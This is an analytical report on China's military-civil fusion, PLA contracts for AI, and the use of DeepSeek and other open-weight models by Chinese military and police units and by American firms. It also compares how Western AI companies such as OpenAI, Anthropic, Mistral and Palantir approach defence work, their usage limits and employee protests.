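In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and make their factories more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping has made it a pillar of his defence policy. Xi wants civilian firms and universities to help China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) write that the policy aims to give the PLA access to civilian technology and expose state arms companies to more competition. Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less often in public, but the goals have not changed.

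The government mostly uses incentives to bring private firms into military work. Since 2013 it has changed its rules to let them compete for more of it. A registered supplier can receive subsidies and win follow-on contracts that the PLA never advertises. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and Chatham House notes that companies storing data in China must give the state access to it. Also in 2017, the Communist Party created a commission, chaired by Xi, to coordinate military-civil fusion.

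The drone maker Sichuan Tengden is the kind of firm the policy is meant to produce. A former deputy chief engineer at a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested in it. It sold a combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call the sale one of the first known cases of a firm outside the state sector supplying a complete military system. Tengden reports no state ownership, but calling it independent of the state would be misleading.

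### What the contract notices show

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the notices with keyword searches, used language models to sort them and extract the details, and checked a sample by hand. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations. The researchers classified the 338 that had won two or more by how they described their own ownership.

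| Type of supplier | Organisations | Contracts | Disclosed value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned firms | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |
| Firms reporting no state ownership | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |

The contract count for state firms is an estimate based on the total and average values of their contracts. Firms reporting no state ownership make up almost three-quarters of these suppliers, but they won only about half of the contracts and 26 per cent of the disclosed money. State firms won 63 per cent of the money. China Electronics Technology Group, a conglomerate that makes radars and drone software, won 90 contracts, the most of any state firm. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, won 92 together with its affiliates. The only firm outside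 the state sector to win at least 20 was iFlytek Digital, which supplied a speech translation system.

Civilian universities also won work with clear military uses. In January 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a study of automated "kill webs" that would direct weapons at sea and adjust as the battle changed. According to *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* (Chin, 2025), the military announced six days later that the university had won a contract to build such a system.

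Money seems to attract suppliers, since the records show that 3,789 organisations bid for these contracts. Firms of each of the three types won just over 60 per cent of the contracts they were recorded as bidding for, which could mean that state firms face real competition. But each notice lists only the three best bids, so the true success rates must be lower and may differ more between types.

The public notices leave out classified contracts, which probably include the most important ones. The notices that disclose a price total $535.5 million over two years. The Pentagon's four agreements with AI companies in July 2025 have a combined ceiling of $800 million, but these figures are a poor guide to which military spends more, because the first omits secret work and the second is a maximum. The definition of AI is also broad, covering drones, virtual reality and smart factories. The notices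 end in December 2024, just before DeepSeek became famous, so they contain almost no evidence of how the PLA uses frontier models.

### How DeepSeek reaches a military unit

The PLA can use a civilian model without any help from the company that made it. DeepSeek, for example, publishes its models' weights. A military unit that wants a translation system, say, posts a tender and may name DeepSeek in its requirements. The winner is usually an integrator, which downloads the model, connects it to the unit's data and installs it on secure machines. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company with clearance for classified projects, won one of the largest such contracts. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reports that the company builds its systems mainly on Huawei's chips.

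Palantir plays a similar role for the Pentagon, but Anthropic could still refuse the Pentagon's terms because it controlled its model. A developer that has published its model's weights can no longer withhold them.

Tenders are the best evidence of military interest. Reuters (2025) reviewed procurement notices and patents and found a dozen tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Cheung and Lau found dozens naming DeepSeek over six months, though Reuters could not verify all of them. Both counts are small for a procurement website that posts about 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick quote several tenders in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August 2025 a unit wanted DeepSeek for translation, flight-path analysis and comparing images. Others wanted it to help command groups of unmanned vehicles,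 support "psychological attack" systems, or work with a range for practising cyberattacks.

These documents prove that units asked for such systems, but not that the systems were delivered or worked. McFaul and Bresnick were also arguing for tighter chip controls, but their quotations are valid whatever one thinks of that policy.

There is less evidence of actual use. A senior engineer who worked on China's J-15 and J-35 fighter jets said publicly that his team was using DeepSeek for aircraft research. Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence about cyber threats, judges it "likely" in its report *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence work. That judgement relies on a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the model, and contractors have a reason to exaggerate.

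PLA specialists disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. Specialists at an army academy wrote that DeepSeek's large R1 model would not fit on small drones. They wrote that the more compact V3 would fit, but was worse at reasoning and sometimes proposed overly aggressive targets. Other Chinese analysts worry that an enemy could study an open model for weaknesses.

Some Chinese military research also draws on American AI models. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Researchers at military and security-linked institutions had used the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese systems. Such documents are good evidence that researchers ran experiments, but only weak evidence that the resulting systems are in service.

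### Competing for customers

McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. These laboratories publish weights partly to attract attention. In an interview quoted by Lawfare, a product director at Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said that being open was "necessary" for now if people were to use its models. Competition led other companies to publish weights too. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to do so.

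*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to different models. In August 2026, open-weight models handled 60 per cent of American traffic on OpenRouter, measured in tokens, and most of those models were Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so the 60 per cent probably overstates the share among all American users, but it excludes companies that run Chinese models on their own machines.

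The investor Martin Casado estimated that an American start-up pitching with open-weight models had about an 80 per cent chance of using Chinese ones. This much-quoted figure applies only to those start-ups, not to American start-ups in general, as the newsletter Memorandum points out.

The Chinese state has its own reasons to encourage companies to release open models. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, lists prestige abroad, lower revenue for American laboratories, and eventual sales of Chinese cloud services. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that cheap open models let Chinese factories, logistics firms and robot makers adopt AI quickly, and that their use generates real-world data.

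The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese systems gives the Communist Party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, the success of Chinese models abroad is weak evidence that the state directs the companies, because they could have the same success without state direction.

How much leverage open-weight models give China is also uncertain. Lawfare compares them with the Chinese telecoms equipment that Ethiopia installed about twenty years ago. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to regain a stronger position. A downloaded model is easier to keep using without its maker than a telephone network, but its users still depend on the developer for new versions.

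### The House chairmen's report

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook* (House Homeland Security and China Select Committees, 2026). Their inquiry, which began in April, studied three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models: Airbnb, Anysphere and the food delivery company DoorDash. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Qwen on computers in the United States, where an assistant handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere built the coding model in its Cursor product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

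The chairmen warn that Chinese AI models could repeat the problem with Huawei. A House committee called the company's equipment a threat in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen argue that models are harder to trace than equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. They also write that Chinese developers keep prices low with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute.

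The chairmen's evidence of dependence is mixed. Airbnb and DoorDash had no contracts with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing, so those developers gained users but no revenue. Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. It also had a commercial reason to do so. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that SpaceX, which develops the rival Grok models, bought Anysphere in August. The chairmen write that replacing a model can take months, which is costly but much quicker than replacing a national telephone network.

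Uren finds the section on security risks "a bit handwavy", since it warns of problems that ordinary tests might miss, which is true of any AI system. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the model's outputs as untrusted. The chairmen's most specific warning is about hacking. They cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. American firms would not reduce this serious danger by giving up Chinese models, because attackers could still download them.

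The report makes 12 recommendations, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). One would bar Chinese models from federal contract work. Another would create an American open-weight programme with public computing power. In Uren's view, the programme is the better idea because firms will keep using Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative.

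### Police forces and local government

Chatham House judges that China prioritises spreading less advanced AI through everyday life, although it has also worked towards human-level AI since 2017. Cheung and Lau write that public bodies adopted DeepSeek widely during 2025. The police are the best-documented local example. Some forces have connected DeepSeek to video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds, while others use it to combine case files, write incident reports and advise officers on the street.

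Most Chinese police AI projects are still pilots, although police journals describe a shift from responding to crimes to predicting them. Local bureaus still rely on large numbers of staff, and officers mostly use DeepSeek to draft documents. A system that summarises reports today may help a government watch its critics once officers connect it to enough records. Much of this is state demand for AI, but it serves political control more than defence.

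### How chip shortages shape the state's plans

The state intervenes most visibly in chips. China cannot yet make as many of the most advanced AI chips as it wants, and American export controls limit what it can buy. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* summarises the Review Commission's 2026 annual report, which found that Huawei and Cambricon still lag behind Nvidia and that Chinese firms had rented Nvidia chips remotely in countries such as Malaysia. In November the US Commerce Department issued a rule intended to stop such rentals.

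Beijing has responded by pushing its companies towards domestic chips. McFaul and Bresnick report official guidance to limit laboratories' use of foreign chips. DeepSeek and Alibaba have promised to run their models on more Chinese chips, and Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips. A laboratory seeking only to win customers would probably choose Nvidia's better chips when it could get them, so the state is putting long-term security ahead of the companies' immediate interests.

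The PLA does not always follow the policy. Many of its tenders require domestic technology, but in May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a tiny number by commercial standards, to run DeepSeek and Qwen models. American law bars it from buying them. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, and it may not want to, but some units clearly still seek them.

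Publishing weights also helps Chinese developers cope with the chip shortage. A foreign company that downloads a Chinese model runs it on the company's own chips, so the developer can gain users without having the data centres to serve them. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open weights as a hedge against American chip bans and a way to build a wider market for Chinese chips.

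### Defence-first, or a market that the state steers?

China combines market-first and defence-first development, but in frontier models the market comes first. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* cites a Stanford estimate that government funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, or nearly $8 billion a year. An older CSET estimate put military spending on AI at more than $1.6 billion a year. The estimates cover different periods and types of spending, so they can only be compared roughly, but they suggest that the state has done more to build an AI industry than to buy from one. China is closer to defence-first in chips and in weapons, where state arms firms still win most of the disclosed money.

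If Beijing treated frontier models mainly as weapons, it would probably not let companies publish them for American firms and foreign armies to download. Tech Policy Press's *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* notes that Beijing could stop such releases but allowed DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. That could change. The House chairmen cite reports that Chinese officials have considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. China may also have secret military programmes that tenders would not reveal.

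The public evidence therefore does little to support the idea that the United States needs a state-run project because China has one. It better supports the claim that China would keep going if America stopped, since Chinese companies would still have customers to win. But they might progress more slowly. The chairmen accuse the leading Chinese developers of using fake accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and if that copying matters as much as the chairmen believe, the speed of China's progress depends partly on America's.

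## How AI companies approach defence and government work

Chinese integrators build military systems on models that DeepSeek and Alibaba made for ordinary customers. Western companies divide the work in a similar way. Palantir, Anduril and Helsing built their businesses around defence and mostly use other companies' general-purpose models. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI train frontier models and added defence work after building commercial businesses. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada also train their own models, and market them largely as a way to avoid dependence on American suppliers.

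| Company | What it sells to governments | Government share of revenue | What it refuses, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Software that connects data and models to military decisions | 41% from the US government | Some customers |
| Anduril | Drones, sensors and software that links them | Not published, probably almost all | Little public detail |
| Helsing | Strike drones, software for fighter jets | Not published, probably almost all | Customers that are not democracies |
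| OpenAI | ChatGPT, models for classified networks, cyber defence | Not published | Mass domestic surveillance; grave decisions without human judgement |
| Google | Gemini, cloud services | Not published | General commitments on oversight and international law |
| Anthropic | Claude, partly through Palantir and Amazon | Under 1% | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |
| xAI, part of SpaceX | Grok | Not published; about 20% for SpaceX in 2025 | Accepts any lawful use |
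| Mistral | Models and agents on the customer's own machines | 10–15% from defence | Some customers |
| Cohere | Language models on the customer's own machines | Not published | Little public detail |

### Companies built around defence

In the third quarter of 2026 Palantir earned more from American companies than from the American government for the first time. Palantir (2026) reported $984 million from the companies and $953 million from the government, out of total revenue of $2.313 billion. Its US government revenue had still nearly doubled from $486 million a year earlier, according to The Vanguard USA's *Palantir U.S. commercial revenue passes government sales* (2026). Total revenue grew just as fast, so the US government's share stayed at about 41 per cent. The share from customers outside the United States fell from about a quarter to a sixth. Those customers include foreign governments,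 so the share from all governments is higher than 41 per cent.

Palantir has also taken up the word "sovereign". Its chief executive, Alex Karp, credits the company's latest growth to a "Sovereign AI movement" that divides institutions into "haves and have nots". Under this name, Palantir sells an open-weight model that is trained further for the customer's work and connected to the customer's data. No laboratory can withdraw such a model, but the customer still relies on Palantir for the software around it, much as the Pentagon does with Maven.

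Anduril and Helsing make weapons as well as software. They train specialised models, for example to recognise a vehicle from the air, and work with the laboratories on more general ones. Anduril announced a partnership with OpenAI on defences against drones in December 2024. Helsing, which is based in Munich, announced one with Mistral two months later. Neither publishes a breakdown of its revenue, but armed forces are nearly their only customers.

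### Commercial laboratories that added defence

Anthropic is the only one of the four American laboratories with a published figure for the share of its revenue that comes from government, which is below 1 per cent. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June 2026, so investors could not yet read its accounts (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). Sacra, an investment research firm, puts the company's revenue at about $50 billion a year in its profile *OpenAI*, with more than half coming from businesses. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon is worth at most $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Google's parent, Alphabet, does not publish a government share either, but its advertising income is so large that the share must be small.

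xAI is harder to place because it has belonged to SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, since February 2026. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) reports that a fifth of SpaceX's $18.7 billion revenue in 2025 came from US agencies. That total already includes xAI and the social network X. Much of the government money pays for rockets and satellites, since SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 larger national security missions that year. The figure therefore shows how much Musk's company depends on Washington, but almost nothing about what Washington pays for Grok.

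SpaceX's dependence has probably fallen since. Its AI division brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just over half of the company's revenue, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). Much of that came from renting computing capacity to other AI companies, including Anthropic and Alphabet.

### Selling independence from American suppliers

Defence accounts for 10 to 15 per cent of Mistral's revenue, and its customers include the armies of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, according to Boursorama's *IA et défense* (2026). The company's annualised revenue was more than $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. At that rate, defence would bring in roughly $40 million to $60 million a year, less than the average annual ceiling of a single Pentagon agreement.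 Counting civilian government customers would raise the government share of revenue, but Mistral has not said by how much.

Mistral once presented itself as a direct rival to OpenAI. *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* says the company now grows by selling guarantees of sovereignty, and attributes the change to a shortage of computing power and money. Mistral was aiming for annual revenue of $1 billion by the end of 2026, while Anthropic had already reached a rate of about $45 billion by May, according to Swissinfo's *Empresa francesa de IA Mistral visa fortalecer sua posição*.

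Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a French commission of inquiry that Anthropic's Mythos should not scan the army's code for flaws, because this would create a dependence that is nearly impossible to reverse. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* also reports his claim that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws.

He has a product to sell, and the argument about dependence is weaker than it sounds, because an army can stop scanning its code at any time. A better reason for caution is that a foreign supplier might learn where the code is weak. The army could avoid that by running the foreign model on its own isolated machines, if the supplier agreed.

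Mistral is not fully independent, because some of its products still run on American clouds. It is investing €4 billion in data centres in France and elsewhere in Europe. Its planned Swedish site will use the same chips to serve customers during the day and train new models at night. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion, which it called the largest share sale by a European technology company, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI lève trois milliards d'euros pour étendre sa « couche d'IA souveraine »* (2026). Mensch still says he cannot spend $50 billion on a data centre before the demand exists. He wants the law to require public bodies to buy AI and cloud services from European suppliers, which would create some of that demand.

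Cohere, based in Toronto, also sells language models that banks, companies and governments can run on their own machines. In December 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million towards computing power, so the state helps fund the company and buys from it. Figures for Cohere's government revenue are hard to find.

### From banned uses to chosen customers

OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Google withdrew its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Google replaced the pledge with general commitments to human oversight and widely accepted principles of international law. Employees and journalists will find it much harder to hold the company to these commitments, because almost any government will say that it respects both.

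OpenAI's policy has become more detailed since 2024. On 27 February 2026, shortly after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff what limits the Pentagon would accept in a deal with the company. Fortune (2026) reported that these were essentially the same as Anthropic's. The wording OpenAI first agreed to was looser, and it then sought further limits. OpenAI wrote in a 2 March update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the agreement now rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data that agencies buy from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

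On surveillance and other civil matters, the July 2026 principles are stricter than the contract. For example, OpenAI rules out letting a model determine by itself that someone meets the legal standard for arrest. On force, the principles are more permissive. OpenAI will not support systems that attack targets without "appropriate" human authorisation, but a person need not approve each attack if people have made an informed decision about the type of target, the area and the length of time. An officer could probably send a drone over a section of the front line for two hours to attack any tank it found there, although the principles call for closer review of such systems.

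Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises this as a ban on using the technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI describes its contracts in the same words, and readers could easily think they rule out the drone.

OpenAI plans to judge government work case by case and expects its decisions to build up into something like case law. It promises to share these precedents with its staff, as far as secrecy allows, but does not promise to publish them. Outsiders will be able to read the rules without seeing how the company applies them.

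Mensch rejects this kind of review altogether. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," he said in May, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026). He argues that a defence ministry has far more legitimacy than a technology supplier and understands the threats better. RTÉ (2026) reported that when Pope Leo warned against using AI in war, Mensch replied that Europe's adversaries were already using it. He does accept responsibility for choosing whom to work with. Companies built around defence take much the same view. Palantir told investors in 2020 that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party, and Helsing says it sells only to democracies.

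Choosing which customers to supply is simpler than choosing which uses to allow, and it avoids the objection that an unelected company is setting limits on a government. But governments change, and so do their uses of products they already have. A company that approved a ministry in 2025 has little basis for objecting if a new minister uses the same software against protesters in 2028. OpenAI's principles at least allow it to narrow, suspend or end a partnership.

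### Employee protest since 2024

Employees have lost most of the public disputes over military work since 2024. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. It dismissed more soon afterwards but kept the contract. In 2026 nearly 600 Google employees failed to stop the company's agreement for classified networks. Boursorama reports that Google DeepMind staff in Britain also organised that spring against military use of their technology by Israel and the United States.

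Microsoft is a partial exception. In September 2025 it cut off some services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry, after months of employee protests and a Guardian investigation into the use of its cloud to store Palestinians' phone calls. Its president, Brad Smith, thanked the newspaper for its reporting. The company had dismissed several of the protesters a few weeks earlier, so their campaign may have mattered mainly by keeping the subject in the news.

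OpenAI's staff had more visible influence. The company renegotiated its Pentagon contract after criticism from inside and outside the company, and Altman admitted he had rushed the deal. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the new terms "a significant improvement" on surveillance but said they did not address autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2026). Some employees wanted independent lawyers to read the whole contract and report back to concerned staff.

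Before publishing its July principles, OpenAI held listening sessions and brought in David Kris, a national security expert, to run the process and give his own judgement. *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) presents this as a company-wide effort. It is less than those employees had asked for, since principles can promise more than a contract does. Staff seem to have most influence over the wording of deals that management has already decided to make, and even then it helps if outsiders also complain.

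Altman also gave his staff an argument for continuing to work with the Pentagon. Business Today (2026) reported that he hoped the best models would keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them", and predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want". The Pentagon replaced Anthropic quickly, which supports his argument. But the same reasoning, like the argument for an arms race, would justify almost any concession, because there will nearly always be a competitor willing to concede more.

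### What defence customers change in the product

Governments increasingly get their own versions of commercial models. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security agencies that refuse less often when working with classified material. Anthropic later refused the same customers two military uses. The two positions are compatible, since a contract can still forbid particular uses of a model that refuses less.

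It is unclear how far OpenAI has gone in this direction. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that a clause requiring "minimal refusal rates" appeared only in a draft. The Intercept had asked the government for final documents only, and none it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard this. OpenAI's denial is specific, and a false one would carry legal risk for a company preparing to sell shares, so it is plausible that the clause appeared only in a draft. Publishing the relevant page of the signed contract would settle the matter.

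Defence work also affects where a model runs. OpenAI's classified service is available only through the cloud, and cleared OpenAI employees help run it, according to Sacra's *OpenAI Pentagon Deal Sets Procurement Standard*. This lets OpenAI keep control of its safeguards but leaves the Pentagon dependent on the company's continued cooperation, a dependence that Trump's June memorandum was meant to prevent. Mistral instead gives the customer control, and so loses most of its ability to see or stop misuse.

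The companies' staff change as well. Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to the US defence secretary. Someone with that experience knows how a commander will read a contract term. She may also accept the military's view of what limits are reasonable more readily than an engineer would, which is a good reason for OpenAI to let outsiders see some of its decisions.

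Mistral sells military headquarters staff a platform of agents that combine data from many sources. It also makes small models that fit inside drones and other weapons to give them more autonomy. OpenAI's work with allies has focused on cyber defence. By July 2026 it had agreed to give eight countries and EU institutions special access, and it was giving selected governments access to GPT-Rosalind, a model it offers for public health and biodefence.

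### Does defence draw companies away from consumers?

Karp and Zamiska want engineers to move from consumer apps to national defence. OpenAI shut down or delayed several projects in 2026, after earlier ventures into video generation and shopping, but demand from businesses and programmers caused that shift. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) reports that OpenAI turned to Codex, its coding agent, after the success of Claude Code helped Anthropic overtake it. ChatGPT still had more than 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI was selling more advertising in it. Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract* predicted in 2025 that the Pentagon's money would make no real difference to OpenAI's revenue.

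Defence work could affect an AI company's priorities more than the revenue from it suggests, since an engineer with a security clearance who works inside a military command is not improving ChatGPT. Yet the Pentagon waited more than a year for ChatGPT and then got a version with basic features, which suggests its needs did not come first.

Mistral is a better candidate. In May it announced a new focus on defence and on industrial customers such as Airbus and BMW. But about 85 to 90 per cent of its revenue comes from other work, and its shortage of computing power is a simpler explanation for its retreat from competing with OpenAI. A company that cannot afford to build the best general model has good reason to look for customers who value something else. Palantir is moving the other way, with sales to American companies growing faster than sales to the American government.

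### Is it easier to refuse without defence revenue?

Anthropic's refusal fits the idea that a company with little government income can afford to say no. By contrast, SpaceX told investors that good relations with US agencies are critical to its business, as Mint reports, and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms.

The rest of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation well. OpenAI and Google also earn very little from defence, and both accepted lawful use as the general rule. Google refused in 2018 and agreed in 2026, but military work was a tiny part of its business in both years, so revenue cannot explain the change. Low dependence on defence revenue seems to make refusal affordable without making it likely.

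Refusing would damage Mistral's product. The French army buys from Mistral partly because no foreign government can interfere, and an army that wants what Mensch calls "absolute sovereignty" over its weapons would be unlikely to accept a veto from a software firm in Paris. Because Mistral sells independence, it has less room to set limits than its 10 to 15 per cent suggests.

Government revenue is also a poor measure of what a company risks by refusing. The government pays Anthropic almost nothing, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that official hostility could harm its relations with commercial customers and partners. It now rents computing capacity from SpaceX, a military contractor with much to lose in Washington, and sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also have defence contracts. Hegseth's order in February would have barred all military contractors from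 doing business with Anthropic. A court struck it down, but if a later order survived, Anthropic could lose much of its computing power.
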